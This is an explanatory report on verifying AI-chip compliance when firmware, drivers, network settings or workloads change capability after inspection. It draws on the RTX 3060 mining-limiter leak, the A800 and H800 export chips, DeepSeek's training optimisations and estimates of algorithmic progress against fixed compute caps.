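# Verifying software changes that alter what inspected AI hardware can do

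## What software can change on an AI chip that has already been inspected

In arms control, verification means gathering information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. Most proposals to verify compliance with rules on artificial intelligence start from the specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies train large AI models and then run them for users. Ansari (2026) gives the usual reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Training a large model takes buildings full of machines that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Governments can restrict who buys the chips. The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is also a rough proxy for what the model can do.

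The operator is the party whose hardware is inspected, and the verifier is the party that inspects it, which may be a government, an international agency or the manufacturer. A verifier can count chips, record serial numbers and seal racks. The operator can still change what the chips can do, because much of a chip's behaviour depends on software that can be replaced without touching a seal.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of applications to sell certain AI chips to China, instead of refusing them by default. One condition is that an independent laboratory in the United States examines every shipment before export, which it may do by testing a sample. The laboratory must certify that computing performance, memory and data-transfer rates do not exceed the figures in the application.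 The exporter must also explain any change to the chip model's specifications since earlier shipments. But the rule does not require another test after the customer installs its own software.

How much this matters depends partly on speed. In *AI Verification*, a brief for a Georgetown University think tank, Mittelsteadt (2021) uses a standard from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, under which verification is good enough if it reveals a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and cancel the advantage. That standard is harder to meet when an operator can make a change in minutes and undo it before the next inspection.

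### The layers of an AI server

An AI server is a computer with several GPUs, often eight. Its lowest layer is the silicon, whose circuits nobody can change after manufacture. Chips also contain one-time fuses, tiny elements that the maker burns to record a permanent setting. Fuses can hold security keys or switch off parts of a chip. Makers often sell chips with some units disabled because few large chips leave the factory without a flaw. According to NVIDIA (2022), the dominant maker of AI chips, the full design behind its H100 GPU has 144 processing units, of which the fastest H100 uses 132 and a cheaper version uses 114.

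The next layer is firmware, low-level software stored on the device that starts it and controls functions such as clock speed. The driver, one layer up, is the software on the host computer through which programs use the chip. Driver tools let administrators adjust settings. NVIDIA's (2023) data sheet for its H200 GPU lists the power limit as configurable up to 700 watts, and a lower limit generally slows heavy calculations. Libraries are collections of ready-made routines that programmers call instead of writing their own, for tasks such as multiplying matrices or passing results between chips. Network settings determine which servers in a cluster can exchange data and how quickly. The top layer is the workload, the computation the machines are running at a given moment.

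| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | What a visiting inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon and fuses | The manufacturer; later burning of spare fuses works in one direction only | Years for a new design | Model and serial number; fuse settings only with special equipment |
| Firmware | The operator installs it; many devices accept only versions that the manufacturer has approved | Minutes, usually with a restart | A version number, which the firmware itself may supply |
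| Driver and its settings | The operator's administrators | Seconds for a setting, minutes for a new driver | A version number on the operator's screen |
| Libraries | Programmers, since each program can bring its own copy | Minutes | Nothing, short of examining files |
| Cluster network settings | Network administrators | Minutes; new cabling may take days | Cables and switches, but not the paths that the switches allow |
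| Workload | Any user with permission to start a job | Seconds | Power draw and heat, but not the program |

The right-hand column is discouraging because, as Mittelsteadt notes, AI algorithms leave no obvious visible marks when they run, and the same is true of nearly every layer above the silicon. Letting the inspector use the machine is of limited help, because if the operator has altered the software, the altered software also produces the answers on the screen.

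### How rules measure computing power

Whether a software change matters depends on what the rule limits. The simplest measure is operations per second, the number of additions and multiplications a chip can perform each second. Another is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data to and from its memory. A chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. Interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can exchange data with other devices, matters because large models need thousands of chips working together.

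American export controls combine speed and numerical precision in a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Data sheets conventionally count it as two operations, which is where the 2 comes from. In practice, one can therefore multiply the data-sheet figure, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number.

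The H200's TPP depends on whether its speed is counted with sparsity, a technique that doubles the nominal speed by skipping multiplications in models where a regular share of the values is zero. NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, with a footnote that this assumes sparsity. Without sparsity the speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Using the footnoted figure would give 31,664. The 2026 rule opens case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000, and the Bureau of Industry and Security names the H200 as an example of a chip that qualifies, so the TPP must be calculated without sparsity. The rule also requires memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the H200 has 4,800. The rule doesn't limit interconnect bandwidth, but the exporter must declare it. NVIDIA lists two connections for the H200,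 at 900 and 128 gigabytes per second, for a total of 1,028.

An operator who rewrites a program to use 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers can double an H200's operations per second without changing its TPP. The H200 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit rate, and 989.5 × 16 gives the same TPP of 15,832 as the 8-bit calculation. This is sensible, and perhaps deliberate, in a measure for classifying hardware. TPP is a theoretical peak, so it provides little information about how well software uses the chip.

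The total number of training operations is a property of a training run rather than of any single chip. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Suppose an operator has 1,000 H200s and its program reaches 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed. The cluster then performs about 4 × 10^17 operations per second and crosses the threshold after roughly 292 days. Inspecting every chip on day one would not show whether the run lasted that long. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on computing figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

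### Five kinds of change

A capability-relevant change is a change to a computing system that alters how much AI work it can do, or which kinds, enough to matter under the rule being verified. Most changes in a data centre do not meet this threshold. For example, administrators routinely patch drivers, but a patch that makes training one per cent faster matters only if the operator is just under a limit.

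The most obvious kind of change is switching on a function that the manufacturer had disabled. In 2021 one of NVIDIA's own drivers lifted the company's limit on cryptocurrency mining with its RTX 3060 gaming card. The H100, an AI chip with the same listed peak speed as the H200, has 132 of its 144 units enabled. If the other 12 were switched on and all ran at the present speed, its TPP would rise from 15,832 to about 17,271. That is still below the export threshold of 21,000, but it would exceed the figure in a licence application that gave the lower number. Whether anyone could do this depends on how NVIDIA disabled the units, because a firmware setting is reversible in principle but a burnt fuse is not.

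Better software can also make a chip finish the same operations sooner. A program that makes the chip wait for data wastes part of its peak speed. A programmer can rewrite it to fetch the next block of numbers while the chip is still multiplying the last, and NVIDIA built features into the H100 for this purpose. If the rewrite lifted the 1,000-chip cluster from 40 to 50 per cent of peak, the 292-day run would take 234 days, with the same operation count and the same figures on the data sheet. It would be odd for a rule to forbid this, since it is ordinary good engineering, but a verifier who assumed 40 per cent would overestimate how long the run would take.

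Reconfiguring the network to group machines differently changes what they can do together. An American executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, required cloud companies to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second, as Ansari recounts. Two separate groups of 30,000 H200s in one building would each have a peak of about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which is below that threshold. An administrator who opened a fast network path between them would create a cluster with a peak of about 1.2 × 10^20. The inspector's chip count would be correct before and after the change. This example assumes that the cables are already in place, and an inspector could at least look for those.

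Switching to a different workload requires no change to the machine. A cluster that an operator has declared for answering users' queries can start training a new model as soon as someone submits the job. Power meters help only a little in detecting this because, as Ansari points out, power draw alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation.

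The remaining kind of change alters the monitoring software itself. H100s already contain counters that record arithmetic operations and data traffic, and some proposals would use them to enforce limits. Ansari rates this design the weakest against a determined cheat, because the counters are accessible through firmware and were meant for debugging. Firmware that counted only every second operation would make a run of 2 × 10^25 operations appear as 10^25.

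The last two kinds of change fit the definition only loosely. A new workload changes what the machine does, and matters only under a rule about how the machine is used. Falsifying a counter adds no computing power, but it belongs on the list because it can hide any of the other changes and because an operator would also do it through a software update.

### Hashes, signatures and signed firmware

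Most schemes for checking software use two cryptographic tools. One is the hash, a short code that a public formula computes from a file of any length. Anyone who runs the formula on the same file gets the same code, but changing a single character produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash under the formulas that engineers now recommend. Mittelsteadt, who writes about military systems such as drones, proposes that inspectors record hashes of the approved code and compare the system with them later.

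A matching hash establishes that two files are identical, but not that the file was harmless to begin with. Somebody has to examine the code to establish that. If the operator's machine computes the hash, altered software could return the expected hash instead of the real one.

A digital signature ties a file to a person or company. The signer keeps a private key secret and hands out a linked public key. It signs the file's hash with the private key, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file.

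In firmware signing, the manufacturer signs each firmware release and builds its public key, or a hash of the key, permanently into the chip. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can rewrite hashes the firmware and checks the signature. If the check fails, the chip does not run the firmware. Engineers call this startup check secure boot. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count secure boot among the built-in features that could support verification. They note that some versions of these features are already common.

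Signing makes it hard for an operator to run firmware it wrote itself. But the manufacturer can still sign a version that lifts a limit, and unless the chip blocks older releases, the operator can reinstall one with a known flaw. Anyone who steals the private key can sign altered firmware that the chip will accept. The signature check may not cover the driver, the libraries or the workload. A remote verifier also cannot tell from a valid signature which of several approved releases is running today. That requires the chip to support attestation, in which a device signs a report of the software it has measured on itself.

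### Three questions

A verifier may want to know which software is installed, what the machine can do, or what it is doing, depending on the rule being enforced. An export threshold concerns what a chip can do, while a cap on training operations concerns what a cluster has been doing over months. Baker and colleagues, who study rules on AI models, data and code, argue that whatever the rule, much of the problem is finding out which models, data and code the operator actually used. They divide this into checking that declared uses are what the operator claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses.

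Suppose an operator declares that 1,000 H200s only run a chatbot, and the verifier obtains flawless proof that every chip has approved firmware and an approved driver. The same firmware and driver can also train a model, and they can run at several power settings and under many network arrangements. The proof therefore doesn't establish how fast the cluster is or what it is used for. Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems how to verify the workload when the operator may be disguising the code, even if the verifier can check the system software it runs on.

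Instead of inspecting the software, a verifier could time the chips on a set calculation. A fast result proves that the chips can run at least that fast, but it doesn't reveal whether the firmware contains a falsified counter. A slow result is harder to interpret, because the operator may have lowered the power limit before the test and can raise it again afterward. Watching the chips answer users' queries would establish only what they did during that period, and they could begin training a model the same night.

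## Limits that a software change can lift: the RTX 3060 and export rules on unlocking

In early 2021, gamers were competing for graphics cards with people who wanted to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Mining Ethereum at that time meant computing enormous numbers of hashes to find one that met a set condition, and whoever found it received new coins. A card that computed more hashes per second earned more. NVIDIA wanted its next card, the RTX 3060, to reach gamers, so it made the card slow at mining but left it at full speed in games.

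### The RTX 3060 limiter

*GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), an NVIDIA blog post of 18 February, announced the RTX 3060's mining limit a week before the card went on sale. The driver would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50 per cent. The post also advertised a separate line of NVIDIA processors for professional miners, so the limit also divided the company's customers into two markets.

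A limit that depends on the driver alone is weak, because an owner might install an altered driver. NVIDIA therefore tied the driver to the card's chip and firmware. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quotes a description of this as a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS", where BIOS means the card's firmware. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the protection relied on signature checks on the firmware and the driver. Installing an older driver would not have removed the limit either, since every earlier driver for the card contained it.

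The limiter worked for about two weeks. In the second week of March, NVIDIA released driver 470.05, an early version for software developers and people testing unfinished versions of Windows. Two technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, installed it and found that the card no longer slowed down when mining. PC Gamer reported a full rate of about 50 million hashes per second. NVIDIA had said the limiter cut the rate by half, which would be about 25 million.

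NVIDIA confirmed the reports and withdrew the driver. It told journalists that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which removed the limiter in some configurations. By this account, its engineers had been using code that switched the limit off, which is fairly normal in development, and some of it got into a public release. Smith describes the fault slightly differently, saying the driver lacked the complete throttling code.

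Withdrawing the driver could not undo the release, because copies were already in circulation. The driver had no expiry date, so Smith expected cards to accept it indefinitely. He estimated that a card without the mining limit would make around $5 a day in profit, which gave miners a reason to look for a copy. The damage was smaller because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of its other checks on mining still worked. One of these checked the width of the connection between the card and the motherboard, which made it awkward to run many cards in one machine.

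### What an inspector would have found

Suppose that a treaty had imposed the limit instead of a marketing plan, and that an inspector visited a mining site a month later.

| Check | Result with driver 470.05 installed | What the inspector could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's signature on the driver | Valid | The driver is genuine |
| The driver's hash against the file that NVIDIA released | Match | Nobody has altered the driver since its release |
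| The version number against a list of versions tested in advance | Not on the list | The site is running an untested driver, with unknown effects |
| Speed at mining Ethereum | About 50 million hashes per second instead of 25 million | The limiter is not working |
| Speed in a video game | Normal | Nothing about the limiter |

The first two checks would have correctly passed the file, since NVIDIA had made and signed it. But the inspector would have wanted to know whether the file contained the limiter, and neither check tests for that. Attestation would have given a remote inspector the same information, but not whether the limiter was there.

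The list of tested versions would have flagged driver 470.05 only if someone had tested every driver with an Ethereum mining program before adding it. A list that automatically added each new NVIDIA release would have included 470.05, which NVIDIA itself seems to have released without noticing the problem.

Timing the card as it mines Ethereum is the clearest test, since a doubling of speed is easy to detect. But the inspector would have to know which algorithm to run, because the limiter reacted to only one. If the test setup had triggered one of the checks that still worked, the inspector could have measured the limited speed on a card that mined at full speed in its usual setup. The owner could also have reinstalled an older driver for the day of the visit.

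Journalists found the fault within days because NVIDIA had posted the driver publicly and many people owned the card. A verifier could not count on such a discovery if a manufacturer sent a development driver privately to one data centre. That driver would also carry a valid signature, and outsiders would have no copy to test.

### Direct transfer between consumer cards

When an AI model is too large for one GPU, an operator can split it across two, which must then continually exchange intermediate results. The exchange is fastest when each GPU writes directly into the other's memory. Otherwise the data goes through the host computer's main memory. NVIDIA's standard software disables direct transfer on some consumer cards whose hardware supports it.

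*Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a post on the forum for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, gives an example from a computer with two RTX 5090s, a recent high-end gaming card. With NVIDIA's standard software, the computer reported that direct transfer between the cards was unavailable. With a modified driver, it reported that direct transfer was available, and test data passed between the cards intact. The owner measured a rate of about 14.1 gigabytes per second, and had earlier recorded about 1.9 on the route through the host.

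The owner then used the modified driver to run a language model with direct transfer switched on and off. The test covered short, medium and long prompts, each with one, four or eight sessions at once. The model produced text faster with direct transfer in eight of the nine combinations. The results ranged from 1.9 per cent slower to 4.7 per cent faster, with an average gain of 2.7 per cent.

This is weak evidence that useful speed improved. The owner timed each combination only once and acknowledges that differences of a few per cent may be chance. An earlier test on the same machine, with repeated runs and a different configuration, found direct transfer 5 to 7 per cent slower. Both results come from one person with two cards, and the nine-part test used a single model. That test also covered only answering queries. Training can involve much heavier traffic between GPUs, so the effect there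 might be larger, but the post does not include training measurements.

A 2.7 per cent gain in output would seldom be capability-relevant. Under a rule on data transfer between chips, however, the same change would count as a sevenfold increase, to 14 gigabytes per second. That is still a small fraction of the 900 gigabytes per second of NVIDIA's H200.

The inspector's checks would also have performed very differently here than with the RTX 3060. An honestly computed hash of the modified driver would not match any NVIDIA release. Timing an AI program would probably miss the change, because the effect is about as large as the ordinary variation between runs. A simple test of how fast one card can copy data to the other would find it immediately, if the inspector thought to run it.

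### Limits in silicon, and what is known about the A800

A manufacturer can make a limit much harder to lift than the RTX 3060's by leaving a circuit out of the design or a connection unwired when it packages the chip. No software can then restore the function.

Burning a fuse is also permanent, but the strength of the limit depends on which part of the chip reads the fuse. A hard-wired circuit may read it and disconnect a processing unit, which new software cannot reconnect. Or the firmware may read the fuse and apply the limit. A different version of the firmware could ignore the fuse, so this limit would be only as strong as the controls on who can sign firmware. An inspector could not distinguish the two cases by timing the chip, because it would be equally slow in both.

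A manufacturer that makes a limit permanent cannot correct a mistake or sell the customer an upgrade later. Software locks are attractive to companies because they can be lifted later, but this also makes them troublesome to verifiers.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA's A100, then one of its main data-centre GPUs, ran at exactly 600. A month later, the Reuters report *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) described a replacement called the A800, which a Chinese distributor listed at 400. An NVIDIA spokesperson told Reuters that the chip met the government's test for reduced control and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Wayne Lam, an analyst at the research firm CCS Insight, judged from the specifications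 that it was a repackaged A100.

NVIDIA did not explain in its statement how it had set the limit. HotHardware guessed, without evidence, in *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* that NVIDIA had used a lock like the ones on its mining-limited gaming cards. No public account seems to establish whether the limit is in the A800's silicon, its fuses or its firmware.

The statement presumably means that a customer cannot raise the A800's transfer rate. It may or may not also mean that NVIDIA could not raise it by signing new firmware. The difference matters even to a verifier who trusts NVIDIA, because the company could lift the limit by accident, as it did with the mining limit on the RTX 3060. Measuring the transfer rate of a delivered A800 would not show whether NVIDIA could raise it, but NVIDIA's design documents or a laboratory teardown of the chip might.

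The United States later dealt with these chips without resolving how firm their limits were. Fortune (2023) reported in October that the Biden administration wanted to stop the sales, which included the H800, a similar version of the newer H100, because they might inadvertently strengthen China's military. Even without unlocking the chips, Chinese engineers could recover some of the lost performance by writing more efficient programs, as they did on the H800.

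### Export rules on machine tools

Makers of other equipment also sell products with some functions locked, and governments have had to decide whether a locked function counts when the product is exported. Many of their export rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. Its members last amended the lists in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*, but each country writes the changes into its own law on its own schedule.

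One entry concerns computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal into precise shapes. An axis is a direction in which the machine can move or turn the tool or the workpiece. In contouring control, the machine coordinates movement along several axes at once so that the tool follows a curve. More axes allow more complicated shapes, including some that matter for weapons. The number of axes a controller can coordinate may depend on its software as well as its motors.

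The American version of the entry, 2D002, covers software that makes an electronic device "capable of coordinating simultaneously more than 4 axes", according to *Classification Details*, an unofficial online copy. The entry applies to this software "even when residing in an electronic device or system", so an exporter cannot avoid it by installing the program before shipment. If an exporter sells a four-axis controller and later sends the customer a file that adds a fifth axis, sending the file exports a listed item, even though no equipment moves.

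A British export order of 1994 already contained a version of this rule with the same threshold, in the part headed *2D Software*. It also covered "any combination of electronic devices or systems that collectively contain software" with this effect, so a company could not escape the rule by splitting the program between two devices, neither of which could coordinate five axes alone.

Manufacturers have built the threshold into their products. Beckhoff's *TS5210*, an export version of its machine-control software, can be extended to manage up to 64 axes and spindles in total but coordinates at most four along a path at once. B&R, another maker of industrial controls, marks an item for path control with more than nine axes as needing export approval under 2D002.

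### Export rules on locked encryption

The Wassenaar approach to encryption (scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it) gives more weight to whether the capability is locked. A company may sell network equipment with its encryption switched off, then switch it on when the customer buys a licence. This second step is called "cryptographic activation" in the Wassenaar lists.

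The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the American definition in its guidance, *Cryptographic Activation*. The manufacturer must have built the mechanism that enables the encryption, and the mechanism must be "uniquely bound" to a single unit or customer. Licence keys based on a serial number are one example, and digitally signed certificates are another.

Under the guidance, the main encryption entry does not cover equipment whose encryption is locked and can be enabled only by a secure activation mechanism. Once someone activates the encryption, the equipment falls under the controls. If the lock is insecure, the controls apply from the start. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department publishes a similar exemption for functions that "can only be activated or enabled by means of secure 'cryptographic activation'". BIS notes that an older American exemption had the same scope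 before the rewording that followed the 2016 Wassenaar changes.

The RTX 3060's limiter would have been hard to classify under such a rule. Before March 2021, an official could reasonably have called it secure, because the card accepted only signed software and all the signed software contained the limit. After driver 470.05 was released, any owner could lift the limit with one freely available file that was not tied to a particular card or customer. Cards already exported as locked products could then have been unlocked, and the exporter would have had no way to recall them.

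Both sets of rules also place their duties on exporters, who must apply for a licence before sending the fifth axis or the encryption key. A prosecutor may be able to prove later that an exporter failed to apply. The entries contain no method for an inspector to check whether a controller in a foreign factory now coordinates five axes.

### Whether the chip rules count disabled performance

The thresholds in 3A090, the American entry for AI chips, have no comparable wording about locks. In eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (1996), the government's online text, as amended to August 2026, the strictest part of the entry covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP relative to chip area) is 5.92 or more. The thresholds no longer include the transfer rate between chips, which determined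 the A800's classification in 2022.

Because TPP is a theoretical peak, a manufacturer presumably cannot get under 4,800 by shipping a fast chip at a low clock speed that the customer can raise. It is less clear whether the peak includes processing units that the manufacturer has disabled. The H100 does not help answer this, because its TPP is far above 4,800 whether or not its 12 disabled units are counted.

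Suppose a chip could reach a TPP of 6,000 with every unit running but is sold with a lock that holds it at 4,500. Density thresholds aside, a rule that counts maximum performance would put the chip over the threshold however good the lock is. If the rule counts enabled performance instead, the chip is under the threshold, and a later software update could raise it above the threshold without a licence. A rule modelled on the encryption entry would exempt the chip only if the lock were secure, so officials would have to examine the lock. A rule modelled on the machine-tool entry would not control the chip but would require a licence for the file that unlocks it, which would do little against a file already on the internet.

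Under the entry, an advanced chip is presumed to be a controlled data-centre chip when the factory that made or packaged it wants to export it. The factory can overcome this presumption with a data sheet or other attestation of the chip's TPP and performance density from an approved or authorised designer. But a data sheet normally describes the product as sold and omits its disabled units. The laboratory tests that BIS requires for case-by-case sales to China have a similar weakness, because a laboratory that times a locked chip without examining the lock measures only its locked speed.

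The same note in the entry includes a purely physical alternative. A factory can estimate the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, by multiplying the chip's area by the density of its manufacturing process. If the total for the packaged chip is below 30 billion, and an eligible company does the packaging, the presumption no longer applies. Circuits that the manufacturer has disabled still take up area, so they are counted, and no driver or firmware can change the total. But a transistor count is only a rough guide to speed, and the H100 has about 80 billion transistors, far too many to qualify.

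## More AI from permitted chips: DeepSeek and the H800

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model trained on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 GPUs. NVIDIA sold the H800 in China as a reduced version of the H100. DeepSeek's engineers left the chip's limits in place and designed their software around them.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own account of the hardware, describes two differences between the H800 and the H100. The H800 is slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. Its direct connection to the other GPUs in the same server runs at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, to comply with export rules.

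The legality of the cluster as a whole is less clear. H800s were on sale for nearly seven months before the United States blocked them, according to IFP, an American think tank that favours tighter controls. But a separate rule forbids exporting chips to China for use in supercomputers above a certain performance, and IFP judges that DeepSeek's cluster likely broke it. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but that they installed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

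### How DeepSeek worked around the limits

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and the model sends each token to eight of them, plus one more that processes every token. This design greatly reduces the arithmetic needed. Zhao and colleagues put training at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

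DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so the servers have to exchange data. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2024) estimates that these exchanges would take about as long as the calculations. If a GPU finished each exchange before starting the next calculation, it would sit idle for about half the time.

DeepSeek responded with a scheduling method called DualPipe. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. DualPipe pairs a piece of one batch's forward pass with a piece of another batch's backward pass, so that the GPU calculates for one while it exchanges data for the other. If calculation and data exchange took equal time and overlapped perfectly, the work would take half as long.

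The overlap takes up some of the GPU's processing units, which have to run the code that sends, forwards and adds up the data. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 units for this, about 15 per cent, and asked chip makers to build separate circuits for the job. It also restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses the slower network once per server, and the faster connection inside the server then carries it to the right GPUs.

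DeepSeek also did most of its arithmetic on 8-bit numbers to gain speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range of values, so one unusually large value forces coarse rounding on all the others that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave small groups of numbers their own scales, with some groups containing only 128 numbers.

The chip was a second source of error, because its 8-bit circuits keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up products. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, errors reached nearly 2 per cent. The program therefore moved the running total into more precise 32-bit storage after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25 per cent of its value in 16-bit training.

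### What the training run cost

The full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on the 2,048 chips. DeepSeek multiplied the GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get its widely quoted cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek says this figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and data, because it covers only GPU time.

The main training run took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations (250 billion for each of 14.8 trillion tokens), roughly a third of the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of leading closed models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

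DeepSeek (2026) took the same approach further in a preview of its V4 models. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. With a million tokens of context, it needs 27 per cent as many operations per token as the earlier V3.2. DeepSeek also wrote a new program for overlapping communication with calculation and tested it on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. The program processed ordinary queries 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong programs that did not overlap the two.

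A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per token for each parameter in use. For V4-Pro this gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold of 10^25. But the rule underestimates DeepSeek-V3's training compute by about a tenth, and a similar correction would put V4-Pro just over the threshold. An outsider with only these figures could not tell whether V4-Pro exceeds it.

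### Why an inspection would have found nothing

If an inspector had visited the cluster before and after DeepSeek installed its new training program, signatures, hashes and attestations would have passed both times, because the firmware and driver were still NVIDIA's own. A test of the connection between GPUs would have shown the reduced speed, because the limit was still working.

This case differs from the RTX 3060's, where a mining test would have exposed the missing limiter. DeepSeek changed only the workload, which customers are supposed to write themselves. An inspector's own timing program would have run at the same speed on both visits because it would have lacked DeepSeek's improvements. A power meter might have registered a difference, since programs that keep arithmetic, memory and network busy at once draw more power, as DeepSeek notes of its V4 software. But any well-written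 program can raise power draw in this way.

Overlapping communication with computation and using 8-bit arithmetic let each GPU perform more operations per hour, which weakens a limit on chips. A mixture-of-experts design makes a model more capable for the same number of operations, so it weakens a limit on operations even if the operator reports every one of them.

### Estimates of yearly progress

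Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability. The most cited estimate, a factor of about 3 a year, comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the yearly factor at several and possibly ten or more.

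The highest figure is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates progress of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025.

Much of the gap exists because the estimates measure different things. MIRI's estimate includes post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. It also measures how little computing power developers need to match an ability that somebody has already reached. Matching an ability is easier than reaching it first, partly because a latecomer can train on the output of stronger models. Some recent models may also look more efficient than they are because their developers tuned them to the tests.

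How much algorithms seem to contribute also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a paper on image recognition, explains that an easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant, because early models could reach it with more computing power. Algorithms seem to explain almost all progress when the target is hard.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts a published estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a possible gain of only 20-fold for very small training runs. Epoch AI says that changing some statistical assumptions could move an estimate by nearly a factor of ten, and that better data may account for most of the progress.

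The right estimate for a verifier depends on whether anyone has already reached the forbidden ability. If a leading company has, others can catch up, so a high estimate is prudent. If the cap has stopped everyone from reaching it, there is no stronger model to learn from, and the lower estimates seem more relevant to how long the cap will last.

### A fixed cap after two years

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^25 operations because a dangerous ability takes slightly more than that. If the number of operations needed for that ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls by a factor of 9 in two years. At a factor of 6 each year, it falls by a factor of 36. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 H200s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed.

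| Yearly progress | Operations needed after two years | Time on 1,000 H200s | H200s needed to finish in 292 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 292 days | 1,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 32 days | 111 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 | 8 days | 28 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^21 | 2 hours | Less than one |

Without breaking any rule, an operator that stayed exactly at the cap would by then get the results that originally took 9 × 10^25 operations at the slower rate, or 3.6 × 10^26 at the faster one. The last row is hard to take literally because it extends a trend measured over two unusual years, but it shows how much depends on the estimated rate.

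### Lower thresholds, secrecy or tests

The parties could lower the cap every year to keep it tied to the ability it is meant to prevent, and inspectors could use the same methods with a smaller number. But the parties would have to agree on the rate, and yearly gains of 3 and 60 times imply cuts that differ by a factor of 400 after two years. A cut that is too small would make the dangerous ability legal, while one that is too large would restrict universities and ordinary businesses.

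In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) use the estimate that the hardware needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. They conclude that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a great deal of hardware from the start.

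Starting with a low cap would avoid some of the later renegotiation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Their thresholds for an outright ban on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. That thousandfold gap equals about six years of progress at 3 times a year, or almost four years at 6 times a year. The drawback of a low cap is that it is most burdensome early, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

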